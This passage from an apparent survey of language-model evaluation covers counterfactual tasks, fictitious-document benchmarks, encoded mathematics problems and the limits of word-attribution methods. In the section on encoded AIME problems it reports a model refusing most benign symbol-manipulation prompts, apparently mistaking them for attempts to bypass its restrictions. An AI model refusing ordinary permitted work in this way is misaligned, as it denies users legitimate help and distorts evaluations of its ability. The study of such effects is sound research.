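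On the two BLiMP tasks, the normalized proportion peaked at around 0.5. It cannot exceed 0.5 there, because it averages two shares that add up to at most 1. The pivotal words may therefore have explained nearly all of the shift in the pairs that reached the peak. Prins and colleagues conclude that these words explained at most half of the shift, but this does not follow, because they interpret a value of 1 as a full explanation and the formula cannot produce that value on these tasks. On DUST, a set of ambiguous and unambiguous sentences in which the number of pivotal words varies, the measure sometimes reached 1.

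The researchers also ran a sanity check with 250 pairs of nonsense strings. One string in each pair contained a real word, which should have accounted for the whole difference, but the normalized proportion rose only to about 0.6. They suggest that the real word disturbed the already unstable probabilities of the nonsense around it. Measuring differences in perplexity would magnify such disturbances. If a token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001, its perplexity rises by 900, whereas a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 raises it by only 2. On a logarithmic scale, the first change is only about three times as large as the second.

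The plain proportion is not capped at 0.5, and it did not correlate with accuracy across tasks. Models could score well on gender agreement without concentrating the shift on the pivotal words. This is better evidence that something else contributed, but that was not necessarily a bad heuristic. Swapping the sentences changes the context of every later word, so even a model that handled the grammar perfectly would probably spread some of the shift over other tokens.

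### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

A model may do well on a task because it has learned a general procedure, or because its training data contained many examples of the usual version. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these explanations by changing the conditions of the task. They describe a task as a function $f_w$ that maps an input $x$ to an output $y$ under conditions $w$. For ordinary addition, $w$ includes base 10. A *counterfactual task* keeps the function but replaces $w$ with a less common alternative.

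In base 9, for example, 36 + 48 is 85 instead of 84. Adding 6 and 8 gives one nine with five left over, so you write 5 and carry 1. The column method is the same as in base 10, so a model that had learned the general method should do about equally well in both. Working step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. In another of the 11 tasks, it judged whether chess openings were legal. Its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6% when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, and guessing would have given 50%.

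A model might fail in base 9 because it does not understand the instruction. Wu and colleagues checked this by asking for the next number after a given one, which requires knowing when to carry but little else. GPT-4 was right 90% of the time in base 9. The early 2023 version of Anthropic's Claude was right only 47.5% of the time, so its poor results in base-9 addition are weaker evidence of how well it can add.

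It is also hard to make two sets of rules equally difficult. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10, and base 11 requires an extra digit symbol. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Still, GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, but 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. This suggests that familiarity mattered, because bases 8 and 16 are much more common than 9 and 11, and base 8 is not obviously easier than base 9.

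Adding 16 worked sums to the prompt closed most of the gap, with GPT-4 scoring 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 10. It could evidently carry out most of the procedure, but not reliably from the instruction alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and memorisation can coexist, and their data support this better than they support either explanation alone.

### New numbers in old problems

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, which applies matched test items to school mathematics. It has 100 problem templates in which a program can change details such as names and numbers while keeping the structure of the problem. A model that has memorised the answer to a published problem can't reuse it for the new version. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that much of what looked like mathematical reasoning might be pattern matching to training data.

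Changing the numbers in a word problem can change how hard the arithmetic is, as well as how familiar the problem is. Multiplying by 17 is harder than multiplying by 10, even if the story is the same. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* that if a model fails after such an edit, we don't know whether it failed at the reasoning or at the calculation.

Researchers can learn more by changing a number in each problem and, separately, paraphrasing the original text. In the GSM8K problem about Scotland's unmanned ruins, raising the number of castles from 220 to 300 changes the answer from 44 to 60, while paraphrasing the story leaves it at 44. A model that recognises the problem and recalls its answer should give 44 after either edit. If the model instead works out the answer, it should get both versions right, barring errors in the new calculation.

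The paraphrase serves as a null baseline for the number edit. If accuracy falls by the same amount after both edits, the likely cause is sensitivity to wording. If it falls more after the number edit, repeated answers of 44 suggest recall, whereas answers near 60 suggest faulty arithmetic. However, a model that has memorised only the exact wording may not recognise the paraphrased item and may solve it afresh, so a paraphrase can fail to reveal this kind of memorisation.

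### Real and invented documents

Tighidet and colleagues extended the template method from short mathematics problems to whole passages. They wanted to know whether familiarity with a subject helps a model reason about a document, even when the document contains everything needed to answer.

The 100 templates are based on the introductions of articles, mostly from Wikipedia, about well-known subjects such as the Apollo programme and Toyota. Each template has 12 questions, three in each of four groups: finding a fact stated in the text, arithmetic, reasoning about dates, and other kinds of inference. Each group has one question whose answer changes when the names and numbers change, one whose answer stays the same, and one that asks for information the document does not contain. The correct response to the last is that the answer cannot be determined.

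To create the fictitious versions, the researchers replaced people with people, companies with companies and numbers with numbers. They used rules to keep the results coherent. If a text mentioned 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. Events had to stay in the same order, and lifespans had to be realistic. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions, rules and invented names, and 15 people checked the drafts over roughly 200 hours. They corrected almost half of the question-answer pairs. The researchers made sure that the invented names did not already exist, and they toned down phrases that might reveal the original, such as "the greatest sprinter".

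Each template has ten fictitious versions, which makes 12,000 fictitious items paired with 1,200 factual ones. For question $i$, the measure is

$$\Delta_i = \bar{Y}_i^{\text{fictitious}} - Y_i^{\text{factual}},$$

where $Y_i^{\text{factual}}$ is 1 if the model answers the factual version correctly and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{Y}_i^{\text{fictitious}}$ is its average score over the ten fictitious versions. Questions about the same document are not independent of each other, so the researchers estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole documents.

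The table gives the results for the nine models. The third column of figures covers reasoning questions whose answers change. The last column shows how often wrong answers to the fictitious versions of those questions match the real-world answer.

| Model | Accuracy, factual (%) | Accuracy, fictitious (%) | Drop on reasoning questions with changed answers (points) | Wrong answers that match the real one (%) |
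|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8 | 87.7 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.1 | 86.3 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.3 | 66.4 | 7.8 | 2.5 |

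Every model did worse on the fictitious versions, and the drops in the third column are all statistically significant. Tighidet and colleagues highlight a drop of up to 15.7 points, which comes from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on inference questions. This is the largest of many separate results and has a wide confidence interval (6.5 to 24.8 points), so the range of 6.5 to 8.1 points is a better summary. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.3 to 5.3 points, but a small drop can matter for a strong model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.4 points, which raised its error rate from 4.3% to 7.7%.

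Invented documents might be odd to read, which would lower scores for reasons unrelated to memory. The questions whose answers stay the same are a partial check on this, because the models answered them from the same invented documents. On reasoning questions of this kind, score changes ranged from a 6.0-point drop to a 1.5-point rise, and only three models dropped significantly. Oddity alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the larger drops, although these questions may also depend less on the details that changed.

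The effect does not seem specific to reasoning either. When questions asked only for a stated fact that had been changed, GPT-OSS-120B lost 7.8 points, almost as many as on the reasoning questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 3.1, which was not significant. For at least some models, part of the problem seems to be finding or reproducing unfamiliar details.

Written reasoning did not remove the gap between scores on factual and fictitious questions. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which reasons at length before answering, scored 15.0 points higher than the Instruct version on factual reasoning questions and 12.6 points higher on fictitious ones, so the gap widened slightly. Giving GPT-OSS-20B more reasoning effort did not significantly change the gap.

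### Why simple recall does not explain the drop

The most obvious explanation for these results is that models ignore the document and recall the answer, which Tighidet and colleagues call the Strong Parametric Shortcut Hypothesis. It predicts the drop in accuracy they found on fictitious documents. It also predicts that the wrong answers will be the real-world ones, because the model recalls the real dates instead of using the new ones, just as a model that had memorised the castle problem would keep answering 44.

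Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the real answer. The drop in accuracy alone would have fitted the recall hypothesis well, and the low rate of real answers is informative only because accuracy dropped. Together, the two results show that familiarity affects accuracy but that copying a memorised answer is not the main way the models fail.

The recall hypothesis could still hold if the invented names gave the models nothing to recognise. Tighidet and colleagues tested this by keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. Four models gave the real answer in 1.95% to 3.22% of their failures on reasoning questions, so familiar names did not make them fall back on memorised answers.

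This analysis would miss subtler uses of memory. In one fictitious document, a country called Velanthor was liberated in 1938 and its governing council was formed in 1949. The question is how many years passed between the two events. A model that took one date from the document but recalled the other from the real country's history would give neither 11 nor the real answer. Memory might also help only with the factual documents, by confirming an answer that the model had already worked out from the text. Without that help, the model would be less accurate on the fictitious documents, but it would not give real-world answers there.

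The remaining evidence does not show which of these happens. When the researchers replaced only some of the details, six of seven models did worst with 50% to 80% replaced, then recovered slightly at full replacement. Confusion from mixing real and invented facts could explain this pattern, but the recoveries were under one percentage point. The researchers also counted how often the names appeared in OLMo-3-7B-Think's training data. Documents whose names appeared more often did not show a larger drop. Name counts only roughly indicate what a model remembers, and filtering the facts out of the training data would be a more direct test.

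### Encoded mathematics problems

Golikov and colleagues changed how problems were written without changing their numbers, logic or answers. They took the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, and applied 13 transformations that a short program could reverse. A model that recovered the text would therefore face the original problem.

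Three of the transformations substitute or add words, for example by putting "not not" before adjectives and numbers. Another three interleave two problems by line, word or character, and the model has to solve only the first. Three more reverse the order of sentences, words or letters. The remaining four arrange the text on a grid, for example in a "snake" that runs along one row and back along the next. For every transformation except "not not", the prompt included the rule and an instruction to decode the text before solving the problem.

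OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 3% of accuracy on average across the transformations, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. The five open-weight models lost much more. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking lost 47% on average, and Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, the worst affected, lost about 53%. All models performed relatively well with the substituted words, but Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B dropped to zero accuracy on encodings that broke words into separate characters.

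Golikov and colleagues conclude that reasoning in these models is overfitted to standard formatting. The scores alone do not establish this, because the models had to decode the text as well as solve the problem, and splitting a word into characters changes its tokens completely. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the snake ran horizontally and 65% when it ran vertically. The mathematics was identical, so the 34-point difference must come from decoding the text or from the effect of decoding on solving the problem. Asking the models only to reproduce the original problem would have helped to separate decoding from solving.

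The researchers also tested the models without the encoding. They gave them several ordinary, unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last answer. Accuracy on that problem fell in all the open-weight models tested, which ranged from 7 to 120 billion parameters, while the proprietary models held up better. This shows that the work a model has already written out can reduce accuracy even when there is nothing to decode. It does not show how much this contributed to the losses on encoded problems.

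### Low scores from models that may have the ability

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on the encoded problems, almost as much as Nemotron-7B, but for a different reason. It refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that safety training or filters made it treat the strange text as an attempt to bypass its restrictions. They did not test that explanation, but whatever the cause, the refusals make the score a poor measure of mathematical ability.

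Leaving out the refused prompts can still distort the comparison, because a model may refuse the prompts it would find hardest. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 problems, fails 10 and refuses 50. It might have solved none or all of the refused problems, so its success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90% if it had tried every problem. Reporting the three counts separately is more informative than reporting either 40% or the 80% it achieved on the problems it attempted.

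Length limits create a similar ambiguity. Golikov and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens without finishing. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved nothing. That average is close to the limit, so many of its responses were probably cut off. The researchers describe such responses as unproductive loops. If so, a higher limit would not have helped, but a response that was nearly finished would also have scored zero.

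Linguists distinguish *competence*, what a speaker can do, from *performance*, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Wu and colleagues apply this distinction to people, who might get base-9 sums wrong under time pressure but right with enough time. A matched comparison measures performance. If the model succeeds on both halves, it can do the task under both conditions, at least on those items. If it succeeds on only one, researchers still have to find out whether it lacked the ability or whether something prevented it from using or showing it.

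In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) took calculations from GSM8K and applied nine altered rules, such as making the plus sign mean multiplication or reversing the digits of every number. Models had to infer the rule from solved examples in one condition, while in the other the prompt also stated the rule. A model that succeeds only when told the rule can apply it but has trouble inferring it from examples.

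GPT-4o-mini scored about 47% with 512 examples and no stated rule, and 71.4% with the rule and no examples. From the first score alone, we would have underestimated its ability to calculate under new rules. The stronger GPT-5 scored 87.2% with examples alone, 83.7% with the rule alone and 96.4% with both. Many of its mistakes with the rule alone therefore seem to have come from uncertainty about how to apply the rule, which the examples resolved.

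The kind of error also changed with the number of examples. With few examples, models tended to revert to standard arithmetic, but with more they made new errors while trying to follow the altered rule. Scoring both kinds of error simply as wrong would hide this progress.

A model that ignores the new rule but does ordinary arithmetic correctly should still score about 20%, because the two methods sometimes give the same answer, for instance when the rule swaps two digits that do not occur in the sum. After 64 examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics, scored 20.4%, while the general version scored 34.7%. The specialised model's score is about what ordinary arithmetic would produce, but confirming that it used ordinary arithmetic would require checking its individual answers.

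Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, scored between 1.8% and 8.0%, depending on the number of examples. Failure to learn the new rules cannot explain a score that far below 20%. The model may have been unable to do the ordinary sums or may have given its answers in the wrong format. The grading program only takes answers from inside a special box command, so a correct number written anywhere else would not count. Format and instructions can also affect the scores of larger models. Llama 3 8B's scores had a standard deviation of 9 to 14 percentage points across four wordings of the instructions. Before attributing a low score to missing ability, researchers need to read a sample of the failed responses and try another wording or a more lenient way of extracting the answer.

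## Dividing credit for an output among the input words

Input attribution takes a single output and gives every word in the input an *attribution score*, an estimate of how much that word contributed to the output. Readers can look at the highest scores without first guessing which words mattered, whereas researchers have to suspect a particular factor before they can build a matched test set.

There are dozens of ways to compute such scores, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares the main families of methods and argues that none is free of assumptions. Each method depends on a choice about what it means for a word to be absent, so two methods can score the same output differently without either being wrong.

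We can compare them on the earlier film review, which has two cues, "9/10" and "a masterpiece". Let $x_1$ be 1 if the first cue is present and 0 if it is missing, and define $x_2$ the same way for the second. The classifier's output $f$ is 1 for a positive label and 0 otherwise. In model A, either cue is enough for a positive label, so $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. In model B, both are necessary, so $f = x_1x_2$. Both models output 1 for the full review and 0 when both cues are missing. They differ only when one cue is present, in which case model A outputs 1 and model B outputs 0.

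### Five ways to compute the scores

*Occlusion* is the simplest method. The researcher replaces one word with something neutral, such as a blank, runs the model again and subtracts the new output from the original one:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with word } i \text{ replaced}).$$

Repeating this for each of $d$ words takes $d + 1$ runs, including the one on the unaltered input. In model A, removing either cue leaves the output at 1, so each cue scores 0. In model B, removing either cue lowers the output to 0, so each scores 1.

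*Gradient times input* replaces the repeated runs with calculus. The gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when input $i$ changes very slightly, and the score is

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the gradients for all the inputs. Words can't vary by tiny amounts, so in a language model the inputs are the numbers that the model looks up for each token. Researchers usually multiply each number by its gradient and add up the products for each token. The score estimates how much the output would fall if the input shrank to zero, so zero is the implicit reference.

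In model A, the gradient for the first cue is $1 - x_2$, which is 0 when the second cue is present. In model B, it is $x_2$, which is 1. These scores match the occlusion scores only because each function is linear in each input when the other is held fixed. Sarpong and Commey give a curved example, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. The curve is almost flat there, so gradient times input gives about 0.034, although reducing $x$ to zero would lower the output by 0.993.

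*Integrated gradients* avoids this problem by averaging the gradient over a whole path. The researcher chooses a reference input $x'$, draws a straight line from it to the real input, computes the gradients at evenly spaced points along the line, and multiplies their average by the distance travelled:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

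In practice this takes 20 to 300 points, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. For the curved example it gives the full 0.993. For the two cues, the line from a zero reference runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The first cue's gradient at each point is $1 - \alpha$ in model A and $\alpha$ in model B. Both gradients average one half along the line, so each cue scores one half in both models.

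*Shapley values* come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the early 1950s as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the words are the players. Starting from the reference, the researcher puts the words back one at a time in some order and records how much the output changes as each one arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. If $N$ is the set of all $d$ words and $v(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present, then

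$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 when the first cue arrives in model A and when the second cue arrives in model B. The other cue adds nothing. Each cue arrives first in half of the orders, so it again scores one half in both models. Occlusion distinguishes the two models because it measures only what a word contributes when it arrives last.

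The exact calculation requires the output for every subset of words, which takes $2^d$ runs for $d$ words. With 20 words, that is more than a million runs, so software usually samples orders or subsets at random. SHAP, the best-known family of such methods, includes several ways to do this.

*LIME* removes random sets of words, runs the model once on each resulting version, and fits a simple linear function to the outputs, giving more weight to versions that are close to the original. The function's coefficients are the scores, and they depend on these weights. Suppose we use all four versions of the review, halve the weight for each missing cue, and omit the penalty that LIME usually adds to keep the fitted function simple. Each cue then scores one third in model A and two thirds in model B. With equal weights, each would score one half in both.

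| Method | Reference used here | Cost for $d$ words | Each cue in model A | Each cue in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | The cue's absence | $d + 1$ runs | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | Zero, implicitly | 1 forward run and backward pass | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | 20–300 forward runs and backward passes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley values, exact | Zero | $2^d$ runs | 1/2 | 1/2 |
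| LIME, weight halved per missing cue | The cue's absence | 1 run per sampled version | 1/3 | 2/3 |

### What the scores imply about removing a cue

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are *complete*, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the reference:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

That difference is 1 in both models, and the two scores of 1/2 add up to it. Occlusion is not complete, because its scores add up to 0 in model A and 2 in model B.

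Both methods are also *linear*, meaning that if a model's output is the sum of two functions, each word's score is the sum of its scores for the two functions. Completeness and linearity are attractive because they let the scores be added up without leaving out any part of the output or counting it twice.

However, a reader usually wants to know what would happen if a word were different. Deleting "9/10" from the review leaves model A's output unchanged but reduces model B's to 0. A score of one half suggests a middling effect, which is wrong for both. More careful computation would not help, because the two cues play identical roles. Any method that treats identical roles alike must give them equal scores, and completeness then forces each score to be one half.

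Occlusion correctly measures the effect of removing one cue. But in model A it gives each cue a score of zero, even though removing both changes the output. Mueller raised this problem of redundant causes.

Neither set of scores is enough to reconstruct the model's behaviour, because each set has two numbers and the model has four outputs. An extra score for the pair of cues helps. To compute it, we take the output with both cues, subtract the output with each cue alone, and add back the output with neither. This gives $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ for model A, where the cues are redundant, and $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ for model B, where they depend on each other. Sarpong and Commey describe several similar methods that divide credit among pairs or larger groups. These methods require more computation and produce far more numbers to read, since even a 50-word review has 1,225 pairs of words.

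### Choosing the reference

The scores also depend on the reference, as Sarpong and Commey show with the function of model B. With a reference of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients divides the credit equally. With a reference of $(1, 0)$, where the first cue is already present, the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second cue changes along the path. Both results are correct, but the first compares the review with one that has neither cue, while the second compares it with one that lacks only "a masterpiece".

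Text has no obvious equivalent of zero. Setting a token's numbers to zero may produce an input unlike any the model met in training, and deleting the token can break the grammar. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a single replacement. It averages the response's probability over every token that could have stood in that position, weighting each by how probable the model considers it given the rest of the prompt. The score is the logarithm of a ratio, the response's probability given the full prompt divided by that average. If the response has a probability of 0.8 with the original token and 0.2 on average, the score is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

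Averaging over probable replacements keeps the comparison close to ordinary text, but it changes what a low score means. In a prompt about New York, the most probable word before "York" is "New", so most of the prompts in the average would still contain it. "New" would score close to zero even if the response depended on it completely. Each of two redundant cues would also score close to zero, because the method still removes only one token at a time.

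### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem complete methods have with models A and B is much more general. In the paper's setup, a user knows the attribution scores for an input and wants to know how the output would respond if one feature moved by up to a distance $\delta$ while the others stayed fixed. The user has to decide between two hypotheses, for example that the output would stay constant or that it would rise.

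The theorem applies to methods that are complete and satisfy a version of linearity, meaning that when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature must get the score that its own function would give it. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that the reference lies at least partly outside the range the user cares about. Finally, it assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

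Suppose that the user adopts some rule for deciding between the hypotheses from the scores alone. Its *specificity* is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and its *sensitivity* is the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

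Tossing a coin achieves 50% on each. Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a better combination than random guessing.

The proof relies on being able to change a model's output far from the input without changing it nearby. For example, a model might have one feature, whose value is 1 at the input and 0 at the reference. If the model's output is also 1 at the input and 0 at the reference, completeness fixes the feature's score at 1, but the output could still be flat, rising or falling around the input. Conversely, changing the output at the reference changes the score without affecting the model's behaviour near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model exists for any combination of local behaviour and score.

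This theorem concerns what a user can conclude from the scores of attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients and Shapley values do. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of desirable properties at once, which is a different claim.

The theorem is about guarantees, so scores can still be informative about particular models. For instance, if the user knows that a model is linear, the scores reveal its behaviour exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues also acknowledge that regularities in the training data or the learning algorithm might make attribution more useful in practice. They add that the proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few possible values. The theorem does not directly cover words that are either present or absent, because these have only two possible values, but models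 A and B show that the scores can fail there too.

To test whether attribution methods do better on real networks than in the worst case, the researchers trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, ten networks per dataset. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. Then they checked how well the attribution scores predicted whether increasing the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

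These experiments included no language models. The features in the images were single pixels, which usually matter much less than a word does in a sentence, so the results for text could be better. The plain gradient's advantage makes sense because the tests concerned small changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always reveals whether an output is sensitive to a feature if the change is small enough. Removing a word is not a small change, so this guarantee helps little with most questions about prompts.

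### Querying the model instead

The remedy Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to define the task precisely and then run the model as often as the task requires. To test whether an output is sensitive to a feature, the user draws $n$ random values from the range of interest, runs the model on each, and calls the output sensitive if any run changes it by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$. If the output can change at a rate of at most $L$, this test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

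$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 5% and a threshold of 1%, the expression in brackets is 0.6, so five runs detect a sensitive feature about 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the researchers calculate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to reach a sensitivity above 90%.

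For words, this is the kind of perturbation test described earlier. Four runs are enough to show how the output of model A or B depends on the two cues. Ten words require 1,024 runs, one for each combination of words being present or absent. A long prompt has too many combinations to test them all, so researchers still need a way to decide which words to edit.

One reply to the theorem is therefore that attribution can still generate hypotheses for other methods to test. The theorem rules out guarantees for conclusions drawn from scores alone, but a researcher can use the scores only to choose which words to edit, then draw conclusions from the edits. Attribution then only needs to find influential words more often than chance would. In Chen and Besenk's deletions, removing the word that seemed most influential reversed the label somewhat more often than removing a random one, which is modest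 evidence that attribution can do this.

For this purpose, the equal scores in model A are an advantage. Occlusion would flag neither cue, whereas integrated gradients and Shapley values would flag both, and a few edits would then show that the cues are redundant. But complete methods can also miss influential words. Suppose a review contains two negations that cancel out, so removing either one reverses the label but removing both does not. If the output is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, integrated gradients and Shapley values give each negation a score of exactly zero, while occlusion gives each a score of $-1$.

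Researchers who test only the highest-scoring words would never discover such a mistake. They can reduce the risk by choosing candidates with two methods that fail in different ways, and by also editing some low-scoring words. The low-scoring words provide a null baseline for the edits and show how often words that affect the output receive low scores.

### Preferences of the methods themselves

Ranking words by attribution always puts one at the top, even if none of them had anything to do with the answer. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, used this fact to test whether attribution methods favour certain words or positions. They trained two small text classifiers, BERT and the more recent ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, another mixed "table", "the" and full stops, and the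 third shuffled a set of different punctuation marks. With nothing to learn, the classifiers performed at chance level.

The researchers trained each classifier ten times from different random starting points and applied six attribution methods to 1,000 test sequences. For each sequence, they recorded only the token with the highest score. Without bias, this top token should fall in each of the 20 positions equally often. They measured departures from this even spread with the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence introduced earlier. The distance is 0 for an even spread and at most 1.

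In most cases, the plain gradient, without multiplication by the input, concentrated its top scores on particular positions more than the other methods did. On the sequences of full stops and commas, its distance from an even spread was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT. For ModernBERT, the top token was often the first in the sequence. LIME's distance was 0.07 for the same ModernBERT classifiers and sequences. Integrated gradients spread its top scores more evenly over positions than the plain gradient did, but they fell on full stops more often than on commas.

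The preferences also depended on the model. ModernBERT showed less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 combinations of dataset and method but more bias toward particular tokens in 15 of 18, so the newer model's explanations were not less biased overall.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the methods. A classifier trained on random labels may still react slightly more to its first token, and a method that shows this would be accurate. But the classifier cannot be the only source, because the methods give very different results on the same classifiers. The plain gradient and LIME measure different quantities, though, so some of the difference may not be an error in either.

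Kamp and colleagues then used a real task, recognising whether a text describes a cause and its effect. Each text consisted of three sentences, all with causal language or all without. The test set contained all six orders of each trio, so each sentence appeared equally often in each position. Both classifiers, BERT and ModernBERT, were almost perfect. The top-scoring word should therefore have been in the first, second and third sentence equally often. For BERT, it was in the last sentence slightly too often, especially in texts without causal language. For ModernBERT, on texts with causal language, the distance from an even spread ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for a version of SHAP.

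These distances are small, but they cover three positions instead of twenty, so they are not directly comparable to the earlier ones. BERT may also actually rely more on the last sentence when all three contain the same kind of evidence. The clearest practical lesson from the artificial data is that a high score for the first word or a punctuation mark is weak evidence of reliance until a researcher has checked how often the same method highlights it in texts where it cannot matter.

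Kamp and colleagues also found that the method that differed most from the others was the most biased in all six comparisons for position and in four of six for tokens. They cautiously suggest that unusual explanations are more likely to be unreliable. This pattern is partly expected, because if most methods spread their top scores fairly evenly, the one that differs most from them will also tend to have the least even spread. Methods that agree may also be unreliable, since they may share a bias.

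### Answers longer than one token

All these methods explain a single number, such as the probability of a label or of the next token. A chatbot's answer may contain hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens generated before it. Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for large language models largely an open problem. The same prompt can lead to different answers, computing gradients takes a lot of resources in very large models, and it is unclear whether to score tokens, phrases or whole documents.

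A common approach is to score how much each earlier token influenced each generated token, then add up each prompt token's scores. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that this misses any influence that passes through earlier parts of the answer. Suppose a model works out an intermediate result entirely from the first sentence of a prompt, and its final answer depends 80% on that result and 20% on the second sentence. Counting only direct influences on the final answer would give the first sentence no credit.

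Walker and Ewetz arrange the scores in a graph whose arrows run from earlier tokens to later ones. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that the influences on each generated token add up to 1. Then they multiply the scores along each path and add the products. In the example, the first sentence gets $1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$ and the second gets 0.2. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters, the method improved measures of faithfulness by up to 40% on average.

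The multiplication assumes that influence passes along a chain in fixed proportions, which is not always true, as the hiker and boulder example showed. Discarding negative scores also hides words that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as a simplified way to trace influence, not as a description of the model's internal computation. Checking a path that the graph highlights still requires editing the prompt.

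### What an attribution report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that publish word scores, because much depends on choices that a coloured map of the scores does not show. The first three items define the question: which model and output the scores explain, what counts as a feature, and what the reference is. For instance, researchers who explain a film classifier with integrated gradients should specify whether they divided up a probability or a logit, how they combined the scores of tokens in the same word, and whether they removed the minus signs before colouring the text.

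A study should define what it means for a feature to be absent, describe the path or the sampling of subsets, and list the properties the method satisfies, such as completeness. It should also give the number of steps or samples, the random seeds and the remaining uncertainty. These details matter when two methods disagree. The four methods that ranked "eastwood" so differently in the same sentence may have been measuring different things. Sarpong and Commey advise checking for this, and for approximation error, before treating a disagreement as evidence about the model.

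The last three items are about evidence. Researchers should check that the scores change when they randomise the model's weights or its training labels, report at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and name the known weaknesses that apply to their case.

A study could follow all the instructions on the question and the computation and still report the same scores for models A and B. A faithfulness measure could distinguish them only if it removes the cues one at a time, because removing both cues lowers the output from 1 to 0 in either model.

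## Testing whether attribution scores are correct

An attribution method can produce a convincing ranking of words that has little to do with what the model used. Its *faithfulness* is how closely the ranking matches what the model used. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody knows the correct scores for an ordinary model.

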